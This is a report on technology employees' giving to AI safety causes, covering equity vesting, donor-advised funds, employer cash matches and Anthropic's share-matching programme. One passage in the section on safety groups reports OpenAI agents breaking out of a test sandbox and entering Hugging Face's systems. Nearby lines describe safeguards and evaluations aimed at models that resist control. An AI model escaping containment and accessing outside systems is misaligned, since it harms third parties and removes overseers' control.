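# Technology-industry employees as donors to AI safety causes

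## Who the donors are and the terms needed to follow their giving

Technology-industry employees are a growing source of money for AI safety, meaning the research, policy work and advocacy that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some give part of their monthly salary, and others give shares in their employer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its stock in November 2026, and about half of its staff take part in its programme for donating shares (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

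It helps to keep three groups of donors apart, because they own different things.

Software engineers as a group work for all kinds of employers, including banks and hospitals. They give mostly from their salaries, and their savings may have nothing to do with AI.

Employees of large technology companies such as Google, Meta or Microsoft receive a good part of their pay in publicly traded shares. Their employers spend heavily on AI, so the employees have some financial stake in how it goes, but that stake is diluted because share prices also depend on other businesses, such as advertising at Google.

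Staff of AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, often hold shares whose value depends almost entirely on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its researchers build such models but receive stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet. AI company staff are by far the smallest group. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put Anthropic's workforce at 5,300, and not all of them are engineers. The company's seven co-founders have made their own giving pledges, separate from any made by staff.

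### What AI safety groups do, and why they live on gifts

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in the field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it divides the work it funds into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do. For instance, one grant helped a Stanford researcher build Cybench, a set of tests of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. Safeguards are the technical and legal means of preventing harm. Capacity is mostly people. For example, the training organisation BlueDot Impact has put more than 4,500 students and professionals through its courses.

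Redwood Research is a research group that develops safeguards, meaning safety measures meant to hold even if an AI model actively tries to get round them. Coefficient Giving awarded it about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026).

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an evaluator whose staff test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to judge whether developers are on track to lose control of them. In their best-known study, they found that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

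Redwood and METR both helped investigate the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and TNW reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on site.

Advocacy groups try to change law and opinion. One of them, Public First, backs candidates for the US Congress who favour safety rules for AI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The money came from the company, not its employees. It was also political spending, which US law treats differently from charity, and that difference matters to donors whose money is already in a charitable account.

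Much of this work depends on gifts because it has no customers. Coefficient Giving points out, for example, that nobody has much commercial reason to publish reliable data on AI progress. AI companies would pay for testing, but the evaluator would then be taking money from the companies it examines. For that reason METR takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. It runs on donations, apart from a small contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* states that these donations cannot come from employees of the leading AI companies either, which excludes one of the three donor groups.

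Governments could fund more AI safety work. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that they move too slowly, and that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Berger has an obvious interest in this argument because he runs the largest private funder, but it fits OpenAI's decision to turn to two nonprofits in July.

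### From a share grant to a charity's bank account

Technology workers are usually paid partly in cash salary and partly in equity, which is shares or rights to shares. Employees don't own the equity when it is granted. It vests, meaning it becomes theirs, in instalments over a set period of work, commonly four years. An employee who leaves earlier forfeits the unvested shares. Employees can't donate shares that haven't vested, though they can promise to.

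When employees can sell their vested shares depends on whether their employer is publicly traded. A Google engineer can sell on the stock exchange on most working days, but an engineer at a private company has to wait for one of two events.

- A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. Anthropic opened one in February 2026.
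- An initial public offering, or IPO, is the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. A lock-up normally follows it, a period in which staff and early investors may not sell or transfer most of what they hold. For most holders of Anthropic stock it lasts up to 180 days.

Many donors would rather give the shares themselves than sell them and give the cash. Under US tax rules, donors generally owe no tax on any rise in the value of shares they give away.

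Shares given this way often go first to a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a charity that specialises in holding such accounts. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should get the money. US law sets no yearly minimum payout for DAFs, whereas a private foundation must distribute roughly 5% of its assets each year. The money can be used only for charitable purposes, so it can go to Redwood Research but not to a candidate's campaign. Anthropic works with several DAF providers, including Daffy.

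Many employers match their employees' donations. In a cash match, the employer adds to an employee's cash donation, usually dollar for dollar up to a yearly cap. In an equity match, the employer adds its own shares to those an employee donates. Equity matches are much rarer, and Anthropic's is unusually generous.

Suppose an engineer joins a private AI company and receives 4,000 shares that vest over four years. After two years she owns 2,000. She pledges 600 of them to charity under the company's matching programme and sells another 200 for cash in a tender offer. The company then holds its IPO, and the lock-up prevents her from selling or transferring her remaining shares. When it ends, she transfers the 600 shares to her donor-advised fund, the company adds its match, and the fund's managers sell all the shares. Months or years later, she recommends a grant to a research group, which can't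 spend any of the money until then.

The transfer may come before the IPO, because some donor-advised funds accept shares in private companies. In either case, a pledge, a transfer and a grant are separate events, and a news report that an employee has "given" a certain sum may refer to any of them.

### Earning to give, and the founding of the AI companies

Engineers were funding AI safety work well before AI companies made anyone rich. Many of them came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find where their money will do the most good and donate it there. EA took shape around 2009, when the founders of Giving What We Can began asking people at Oxford to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Money was scarce in those years, so members with marketable skills decided to take well-paid jobs and donate much of their pay, which they called "earning to give".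 Programming suited this plan because it paid well and required little training. At first, these donors gave mostly to charities working on global poverty. They began to fund work on AI risks too as more members came to believe that the danger was serious and neglected.

Earning to give then went out of fashion. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna used their fortune to fund many of the same causes, and a programmer's donation looked small next to theirs. Skilled people seemed scarcer than money, and advice within the movement shifted towards working for safety groups directly. For a time, grants also came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to have earned to give. When FTX collapsed in 2022 and the fraud came to light, nonprofits that had counted on its grants lost them. A contributor to *AMA earning to give*, a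 discussion on the movement's web forum, thought members had moved too far away from donating even before FTX, and further still while its money lasted. The contributor was glad to see earning to give return as one respectable path among several. That is one person's recollection, but the practice did become more common among members again after 2022.

Anthropic's early staff came partly from these circles. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, when both were doctoral students, and spending the ride discussing which charitable causes do the most good. The fullest account of the ties is *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI news publication that discloses Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company,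 have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Both Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism.

Some Anthropic employees besides the founders also appear to have ties to EA. Transformer counted nearly 30 who had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But they are a small fraction of a workforce in the thousands, and most of Anthropic's staff may have no tie to EA. The early employees matter more than their share of the workforce, because people who join a start-up early usually receive the largest share grants.

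### Who else pays for AI safety

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a grants platform, keeps a running table of AI safety funders. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, as updated on 1 November 2026, and cover only AI safety. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
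| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, also active in animal welfare | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund of more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
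| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $15 million | $40 million |

Including smaller funders, the bulletin's 2025 figures total roughly $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of that. Its share falls to around 54% of $1.85 billion in the 2026 forecasts. These shares are approximate because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient Giving agrees with what its staff wrote in a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, though Manifund may have taken the figure from that post.

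Coefficient Giving is also a large donor to individual groups. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists the larger gifts the research group has received, shows about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly two-fifths went to AI safety.

The table has no row for technology employees. It leaves out engineers who give directly to a charity, and it counts gifts made through a pooled fund only as part of that fund's total. It does show that technology wealth already funded most of the field. Moskovitz's money comes from Facebook, and Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype. Employees are newer donors than these founders and far more numerous.

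These donors are appealing partly because there are many of them. Many groups want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, and a policy group's backers affect who will listen to it. Coefficient Giving estimates that it can point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would make. That estimate deserves some caution, because Coefficient Giving also advises donors who give more than $250,000 a year and was asking for more of them in the same article. The need for other funders is easier to believe, given the table. It is less clear whether staff of AI companies can meet that need, since their money depends on the industry that many of these groups exist to watch.

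## Giving from salary and employer matching of cash gifts

Most engineers have no shares in an AI company, so they donate cash from their pay. If they work for a large technology company, their employer often matches the gift. These sums are small compared with a block of Anthropic stock, but the donor doesn't have to wait for a stock-market listing or the end of a lock-up.

### What surveys show about giving from pay

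The closest thing to a survey of these donors is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs among people involved in effective altruism. In the 2024 round, about 15% of respondents were earning to give. The 2020 round was the last to include a question about donation amounts, so the newest figures on amounts are for 2019.

In that round, the median respondent gave $528 and the mean was $7,516, according to Rethink Priorities' *Donations*. The mean was much higher because 1.3% of donors gave about $6.4 million, 60% of the total. The published figures imply that about 1,400 people answered the question, so the 1.3% were roughly 20 people, who gave an average of more than $300,000 each.

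So few people gave so much of the money that the total would be quite different if two or three of them had not filled in the form. Respondents chose whether to take part, and some of the highest earners may have been too busy. The sample also includes many students and newcomers. Excluding people who had joined the movement in 2020 raises the median gift to $761.

The typical gift is a modest share of income. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* put the median at 3.23% for 2018, with 20% of respondents giving a tenth or more. The median was only slightly higher for full-time workers, at 3.38%, so students account for little of the low overall figure. Among full-time workers, 24% gave a tenth or more.

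Even people who said they were earning to give mostly gave little. In the 2020 round of the survey, their median gift was $2,000, or 4.58% of income, and only about 30% gave a tenth of their income. Many were at the start of their careers. In one round, the median income of non-students who were earning to give was $70,000, and well under half earned more than $100,000. Software engineers at Google or Microsoft typically earn far more, so the survey is a poor guide to what they give. Its donation figures also don't separate programmers from people in other occupations.

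The survey doesn't show how much of the money goes to AI safety either. In the 2019 round, global poverty charities still received the most money. Opinion has shifted since then, and Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports how respondents to the 2024 round would divide resources between causes. But these answers are weak evidence about gifts, because a person can rank AI risk first and still give to a malaria charity.

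Even less data exists on giving by technology workers outside effective altruism. MediaPost's *How Much Do Amazon, Facebook, Google Employees Donate Annually To Charity?* describes a poll of professionals conducted around the end of 2020. Across all industries, 26% gave nothing, 32% gave between $1 and $500 a year, and 16% gave between $1,000 and $5,000. Among five large technology companies, the share who gave anything ranged from 65% at Amazon to 78% at Netflix. One Microsoft engineer reported giving 10% of total pay, all of it to help animals.

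### Donors who publish their giving

A few engineers publish records of their own giving, which show things a survey can't, such as what happens to someone's giving when they change jobs. The most detailed is Jeff Kaufman's *Donations*, which goes back to 2003 and lists almost every gift that he and his wife, Julia Wise, have made, along with the income on their tax returns.

| Year | Household income | Donated | Share of income |
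|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $102,000 | $49,934 | 49% |
| 2017 | $289,000 | $142,000 | 49% |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% |

*Earning to Give* (Kaufman, 2012) explains that Kaufman worked as a programmer at Google to fund the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. Wise wrote in *donations and budgeting 15 years in* that "oddities of stock vesting" had raised Kaufman's pay in one year to about ten times what he made in his first job. So a good part of this giving from salary came from Google shares.

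In 2022 Kaufman left to do nonprofit work that he called more directly useful. The couple kept giving about half of their income, but their income was lower, so their donations fell from $400,000 in 2021 to $74,000 in 2023.

The couple gave hardly any of the Google money to AI safety. During the high-income years they gave mainly to malaria charities, GiveWell's funds and funds that support the effective altruism movement. Their gifts to AI groups came later. In 2025 they gave $42,172 through a donor-advised fund and $50,156 each to the Secure AI Project and the American Security Fund. The donor-advised fund money was split equally among GiveWell and three AI groups: the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Civic AI Security Program and the Alliance for Secure AI Action. At least 57% of the year's giving, or about $82,000, went to groups with "AI" in their names.

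The 81% was unusual even for this couple. They drew on savings that year because they thought the opportunities were urgent and expected other people to give more later. Their net worth still rose 18% after inflation over a year, according to Kaufman's *donating 80 while it still counts*. Few engineers who want to copy them will be in that position.

Ben Kuhn, a software engineer, writes in *giving* that he has pledged at least a tenth of his income but tries to donate most of what he earns above a reasonable baseline. Under such a rule, the share of income donated rises with income, whereas Kaufman and Wise kept theirs at about half while their income grew more than sevenfold.

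Technology workers who give generously don't necessarily give to AI safety. In *Decompiling Oppression #149*, McVeety (2025) looked forward to Google's yearly giving week and invited readers to donate a share of their income, at whatever level suited them. He and his husband have committed at least 20% of their income every year since 2020, and the groups he named work on transgender rights, immigration, reproductive rights and civic engagement.

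### How a cash match works, from gift to payment

An employee can request a match by donating through her employer's giving website, or by donating directly to the charity and then filing a claim on the website. An outside company such as Benevity usually runs the site.

Employees are less likely to miss a match if they give through the company's website. At Cisco, staff who gave that way by 30 December 2025 got their match automatically, while those who had given cash or stock directly to a charity had to request it by the same date or lose that year's match. Giving through the website can incur a fee, though. In older rules, NVIDIA warned of a fee of up to 2.5% on card and PayPal gifts, which would take up to $250 out of a $10,000 donation.

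Employers check whether a donor is eligible before they match a gift. Apple matches gifts from people on its own payroll but not from interns, contractors, consultants or agency staff, who do a good deal of technology work. Red Hat, a software company, matches only gifts that employees make in their own names, so a spouse's gift doesn't count. New hires there may wait two weeks for an account.

The charity must also qualify for matching. Microsoft's *CY25 Max the Match* requires it to be a US charity or the foreign equivalent, to have registered with Benevity, and to meet the programme's other criteria. A group that is legally eligible but has never registered may not appear when a donor searches for it.

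The employer's money normally arrives after the employee's. Kaufman's log lists a $10,000 gift to GiveWell on 26 May 2022 and a $10,000 employer match 13 days later. Other programmes take longer, because giving platforms tend to collect gifts and pay charities in batches. A charity that gets a gift in December may well not receive the match until the new year.

Most large companies that publish a cap on matching set it at $10,000 a year. Apple gives this limit in *We count on you. And you can count on us*, Salesforce in *Employee volunteering and giving*, and NVIDIA in *FY23 Foundation Inspire 365*. Google raised its cap from $7,500 to $10,000 in March 2020, as its chief executive announced in *COVID-19* (Pichai, 2020).

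| Employer | Employer's gift per $1 | Yearly cap | Does volunteering use up the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Apple | $1 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Google | $1 | $10,000 (announced 2020) | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | Not stated | $10,000 | Yes |
| Cisco | Not stated | $10,000 (2025) | Yes |
| Salesforce | Not stated | $10,000 | Not stated |

Many companies also pay charities for hours that staff volunteer, commonly at $25 an hour, and take the money out of the same allowance they use to match gifts. An Apple engineer who volunteers for 40 hours has used $1,000 of her $10,000 allowance.

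Some technology companies are less generous. Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, has set its ordinary matching cap at $1,000. Netflix promises a match in its *work life philosophy* but gives no ratio or limit. Caps also change. NVIDIA's was once $2,500.

Because of the cap, the match adds relatively little for someone who gives as much as Kaufman. In 2012 his employer added $12,000 to household gifts of about $50,000. In 2020 it added $10,000 to gifts of about $265,000, which is less than 4%. Engineers who give a few thousand dollars a year can have the full amount matched.

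### Which AI safety groups qualify

Company matching rules mostly follow the types of nonprofit defined in US tax law. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, such as Redwood Research and METR, nearly always qualify. This type covers research, testing, teaching and similar work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. These charities may lobby only as a limited part of their work, and they may not back candidates.

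Groups that mainly lobby usually register under section 501(c)(4), which lets them lobby without that limit. Donors can't deduct gifts to these groups as charitable contributions, and most corporate programmes don't match them. Some organisations run one body of each type. The Center for AI Safety is a charity that does research and public education, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its lobbying arm. A Microsoft engineer who gave to both could get a match for the gift to the charity but not for the gift to the Action Fund.

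Employers don't match gifts to candidates, and the gifts aren't tax-deductible. In October 2025 Kaufman and Wise gave $14,000 each to the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, state legislators who had written AI safety bills in California and New York. Kaufman excludes these gifts from the totals in his log. He has said that the couple has recently prioritized political donations. He no longer has a Google match, so he doesn't forgo one by giving this way.

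Foreign groups can find it harder to qualify for matching. Microsoft accepts foreign charities that have registered with Benevity, so a British research charity can qualify, but a British nonprofit company without charitable status probably can't. The employee's location can matter too. Red Hat warns staff in Egypt, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates that extra restrictions may apply. To qualify more easily, some foreign groups set up a US charity or ask an existing one to accept gifts for them.

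Many young AI safety projects aren't legal entities. They work under an established charity that receives their donations, handles the accounts and often keeps a percentage, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. An engineer who searches for the project on her employer's website will probably find nothing. She has to search for the host charity and make sure it knows which project the money is for. This can work. In 2020, for example, Kaufman's employer matched a $10,000 gift to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which is part of a larger charity.

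With a match, the recipient also takes money from the donor's employer. When Google matches an engineer's gift to a group that evaluates AI models, half of the total comes from the company that owns Google DeepMind. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it could hardly accept the match.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer has $15,000 to give this year, and her employer matches one for one up to $10,000. She hasn't used any of the matching allowance on volunteering. She is choosing between a research charity, which is eligible for the match, and a lobbying group, which isn't.

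If an employee gives $15,000 to a charity and her employer adds $10,000, the charity gets $25,000. If she gives the $15,000 to a lobbying group instead, there is no match. For the second choice to do as much good, each dollar the lobbying group receives would have to do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar the charity receives. She would also lose the tax deduction.

She doesn't have to choose only one, though. The last $5,000 earns no match wherever it goes.

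| How she gives the $15,000 | Employer adds | Total that reaches the groups |
|---|---|---|
| All to the charity | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| All to the lobbying group | $0 | $15,000 |
| $10,000 to the charity, $5,000 to the lobbying group | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| $7,500 to the charity in December, $7,500 in January | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The third row seems the natural plan for someone who values both groups. The fourth works only if the cap resets in January and she won't need the new year's allowance for something else. It also means the charity gets half of the money a few weeks later.

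All this assumes that the employer would otherwise have kept the matching money. That is usually a fair assumption when each employee has her own allowance, but some programmes have a fixed budget that all employees share. Workday, for example, has a separate $250,000 a year for matching gifts after disasters, and pays claims in the order they arrive until the money runs out. In such a programme, one employee's claim may use money that would have matched a colleague's gift.

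Cash matches are a small source of funding for AI safety as a whole. If 1,000 engineers each got a full $10,000 match for AI safety groups, their employers would add $10 million a year, which is under 2% of the roughly $566 million in Manifund's figures for the field in 2025. Matches matter much more to an individual group. Twenty such donors and their employers would together give it $400,000, which could pay for a couple of researchers.

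### Whether matching makes people give more

An employer's match brings a charity more money even if it doesn't change what the donor gives. Economists have mostly studied whether an offer to match donations also leads people to give more of their own money.

The best-known test is Dean Karlan and John List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), which used a politically liberal US nonprofit's mailing to about 50,000 past donors. A randomly chosen third got an ordinary appeal. The rest got a letter that also offered a match, which Karlan and List set at $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. They also varied the most that the matching donor would pay in total and the gift size that the letter suggested.

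Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself, and raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%. Since these increases are proportionally similar, the extra money came mostly from more people giving rather than from larger gifts. More surprisingly, larger matches did no better. Donors responded to an offer of $3 for each dollar much as they did to an offer of $1.

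If employees behave the same way, doubling a company's match ratio would do little to increase what its staff give, though a higher ratio would still send more company money to charity. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an employer raised the yearly cap for each person, because the limit in the letters applied to the whole campaign.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Small Matches and Charitable Giving* (2011), by Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir, tested matches on nearly 20,000 past donors to another charity and found only weak evidence that matches worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, while lapsed donors either ignored the offer or gave less. For *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul wrote to some 14,000 people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera. A match raised the total, including the matching money, but people gave less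 of their own. The opera house would have raised more from them by announcing that a large donor had already given.

A match may reduce giving after it ends. Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich, which asks them each term to give to two social funds. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (2007), he found that a match raised giving while it lasted, but students who had been offered one became less likely to give afterwards, and the net effect on participation was negative. Engineers who leave a matching employer might react the same way, though Kaufman and Wise gave about half of their income both with and without a match.

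None of these experiments involved well-paid staff with a standing match offer from their employer. A company match is available every year and requires a form, unlike a surprise offer in a letter. The experiments give decent reason to think that a match can bring in some people who would otherwise give nothing, at least among those who already like the charity, but little reason to think that it makes committed donors more generous.

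### How much matching money goes unclaimed

Fundraisers often repeat that between $4 billion and $7 billion of matching money goes unclaimed in the United States every year. The figure comes from Double the Donation, which sells charities software for finding matches and so has an interest in the number being large. The estimate is also hard to check. A proper estimate would require knowing how many donors work for matching employers, how much they give outside company websites, and how many of those gifts would be eligible, but employers don't know about gifts that nobody reports to them.

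Microsoft's giving programme is one of the most generous, and its staff gave $255 million in 2025, including the company's match, to 36,500 nonprofits and schools. Even the low estimate of unclaimed matches is about 16 times that total. The estimate could still be right, since thousands of companies offer matches, but a vendor's calculation is weak support for a figure that large.

NVIDIA's *FY26 Foundation Annual Report* is more useful because it reports employee donations and company matching separately. Employees donated more than $34 million in the 2026 financial year and directed nearly $30 million of company matching funds. Some of the company's money was presumably paid for volunteer hours. If NVIDIA still paid $25 an hour for all 122,000 hours staff logged, that would account for about $3 million. The rest would match nearly four-fifths of what employees gave, and some of the remaining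 fifth must have been gifts above the cap. So few of the eligible gifts that NVIDIA knows about seem to go unmatched.

Any large loss must therefore come from gifts that employees never report to the company. Only 37% of NVIDIA's employees took part in its giving and volunteering programme. Some of the other 63% surely gave to charity without claiming a match, and others gave nothing, but the report has no figures that separate the two groups.

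AI safety groups may lose more of their potential employer matching money than a typical charity does, because many of them are new, foreign or hosted by another organisation. This is a guess that national estimates can't confirm. A group could check its own losses fairly easily by asking its donors where they work and whether they filed a matching claim.

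## How Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares

Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares up to a fraction of each employee's equity, so an early employee can get millions of dollars in matching money for charity. A Google engineer can get at most $10,000 a year. Anthropic treats the programme as a significant commitment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a donation-matching document among the fourteen material contracts that Anthropic filed with US regulators before its IPO.

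### The terms

The size of the match depends on when an employee joined.

| Who donates | Shares Anthropic adds per share donated | Most equity it will match | Largest possible match, as a share of the equity grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who joined in 2024 or earlier | 3 | Half | 150% |
| Staff who joined later | 1 | A quarter | 25% |
| The seven co-founders | None | None | None |

Excluding the co-founders makes the match much less expensive. They have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard valued that 80% at $112 billion at the IPO price, so their whole holding was worth about $140 billion. Matching half of that holding three-for-one would have required $210 billion of new stock, or 14% of the company's value at the time.

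Employees choose the charities, and the match doesn't depend on the cause. If a tenth of the donated shares goes to AI safety, about a tenth of the matching shares will too. That proportion would be higher if early staff, who get the larger match, favour AI safety more than later hires do.

### What a pledge commits an employee to

When early employees joined, they could decide how much of their equity to pledge, and the shares were worth far less then. At the start of 2025, investors were reportedly about to value Anthropic at $60 billion, one twenty-fifth of its value at the IPO. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $4 million at the IPO price were worth about $160,000 at that valuation. Someone who pledged half of those shares was promising $80,000 on paper, and people who joined in 2022 were promising even less.

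Many staff can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A pledge becomes final when the shares reach a donor-advised fund, if not earlier.

It's less clear how firmly a pledge binds an employee before then. Canelakes quotes Anthropic describing the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. That description may not apply to other employees, whose pledges fall under a separate plan, Exhibit 10.7 of the IPO filing.

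Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reports that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares for the match, to meet pledges made before 30 September. Reserved shares are earmarked but not yet issued, so charities don't own them yet.

Faisal also writes that none of the money has been given yet, but some probably has. People who follow the programme have described early employees moving pledged shares into donor-advised funds well before the IPO. Anthropic also recorded an expense for the match in 2025, and companies normally do that only once they have made a gift or promised one without conditions. Rijo also found two contracts in which charities irrevocably give Dario Amodei the votes attached to their Anthropic shares. Some charities therefore held stock before the listing, although it may have come from founders or investors.

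An employee who leaves keeps only her vested shares, and the plan document determines whether Anthropic still matches them after she has left. If the match ended with employment and an early engineer resigned before transferring $2 million of pledged shares, her chosen charities would lose $6 million in matching donations.

Employees who leave for a competitor also lose their Class E shares, a new type of stock that Anthropic created for its staff. This doesn't affect giving, because donating those shares couldn't raise money for a charity. They carry limited voting rights and no claim on the company's profits or assets.

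### Two employees with the same grant

Suppose two engineers each hold vested shares worth $4 million. One joined Anthropic in 2023 and the other in 2025, and each pledges as much as the company will match.

| | Joined in 2023 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | $2 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic adds | $6 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $8 million | $2 million |
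| Employee keeps, before tax | $2 million | $3 million |

The engineer who joined in 2023 gives up twice as much as her colleague and directs four times as much to charity, $8 million compared with his $2 million. If he donated all $4 million of his shares, Anthropic would match only the first $1 million, and his charities would get $5 million, still less than hers. She could direct $2 million by pledging $500,000.

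Even the smaller match is very large for the technology industry. At $10,000 a year, Google would take 100 years to add the $1 million that Anthropic adds for the engineer who joined in 2025.

Because Anthropic matches shares rather than their dollar value, all these amounts rise and fall with the share price. If the price halved before the transfer, the early employee would direct $4 million instead of $8 million, but the ratio would stay the same.

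### What giving costs the employee

Without a match, a donor gives up $1 of stock for every $1 a charity gets. A one-for-one match reduces that cost to 50 cents, and a three-for-one match reduces it to 25 cents.

Tax can reduce it further. Suppose an engineer's shares have risen so much that she would owe 30% of the proceeds in tax if she sold them. Each $1 of stock would then leave her with only 70 cents.

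| Match | Stock given up per $1 that reaches charity | Cost to the donor after allowing for the tax on a sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 70 cents |
| One for one | 50 cents | 35 cents |
| Three for one | 25 cents | 17.5 cents |

The 30% is only an illustration. An employee who paid income tax on her shares when she received them avoids tax only on their gain since then. She can usually also deduct the gift from her taxable income, which further lowers its cost to her. But US law limits how much income a donor can offset this way each year, and an engineer who gives millions of dollars at once may well reach the limit.

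Once an early employee has pledged half of her equity, Anthropic doesn't match further gifts, so getting another dollar to charity costs her four times as much. Employees who pay attention to this have a reason to stop at exactly half.

A generous match could also lead some people to give less of their own money. With a three-for-one match, someone who wants her charities to get $2 million can give $500,000 of her own shares and keep the $1.5 million she would otherwise have given. Donors in Karlan and List's study gave no more when the match was three for one than when it was one for one, but they weren't deciding what to do with half of their wealth. Anthropic's early staff may also have found it easier to pledge because their shares were worth so little when they joined, so the timing of the offer could have mattered as much as the ratio.

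### Why newer staff get a smaller match

Anthropic originally offered to match employees' gifts of shares three to one, on up to half of their equity, and listed this benefit on its job board in 2022. By early 2025, it offered new recruits a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their equity, according to its careers page. Employees who had already pledged shares under the old terms kept those terms.

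Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly, but cost is a likely reason. Under the old terms, the match could cost one and a half times as much as the equity grant itself. If Anthropic gave a recruit $4 million in shares, it might have to issue another $6 million to charities. Under the new terms, it would have to add at most $1 million. Anthropic went on to hire thousands of people, so keeping the old offer could have become very expensive.

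The company may also have needed the benefit less. A matching programme is worth most to applicants who already want to donate, and a young company recruiting people worried about AI risks had good reason to appeal to them. By 2025, Anthropic's shares were attractive enough to bring in applicants without such a large match.

Few people expected the programme to become so large. An outside estimate in early 2025 put staff gifts at about $90 million a year before any match, based on the assumption that a fifth of employees would donate a fifth of their equity over four years. Another observer called that assumption very optimistic. About half of the staff now take part, and the company's value has risen twenty-five-fold since the estimate.

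### Who pays for the match

Anthropic matches employees' gifts with newly issued Class N shares, which carry no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares otherwise have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, and they generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. A charity can therefore sell them at the normal market price.

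The buyer gains a vote that the charity didn't have, but this has little effect on who controls the company. The co-founders hold a special share through a company of their own, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally.

Issuing shares costs Anthropic no cash. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each existing share becomes a slightly smaller part of the company. The size of this dilution depends on the company's total number of shares, which can be estimated from another gift. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares to its Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund separate from the employee match. Canelakes reports that this was 5% of the company's fully diluted shares, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion, including shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

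The 550 million shares reserved for the match equal about 3.2% of that total. If the total included none of them, issuing them all would reduce a 1% stake in Anthropic to about 0.97%. The total probably included some of them, which would make the further dilution smaller.

This cost falls on everyone who held shares before the IPO, including Google, Amazon, the co-founders and employees who have pledged nothing. But investors who bought at the IPO probably paid a price that allowed for the reserve, because Anthropic had disclosed it beforehand.

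### How the match appears in Anthropic's accounts

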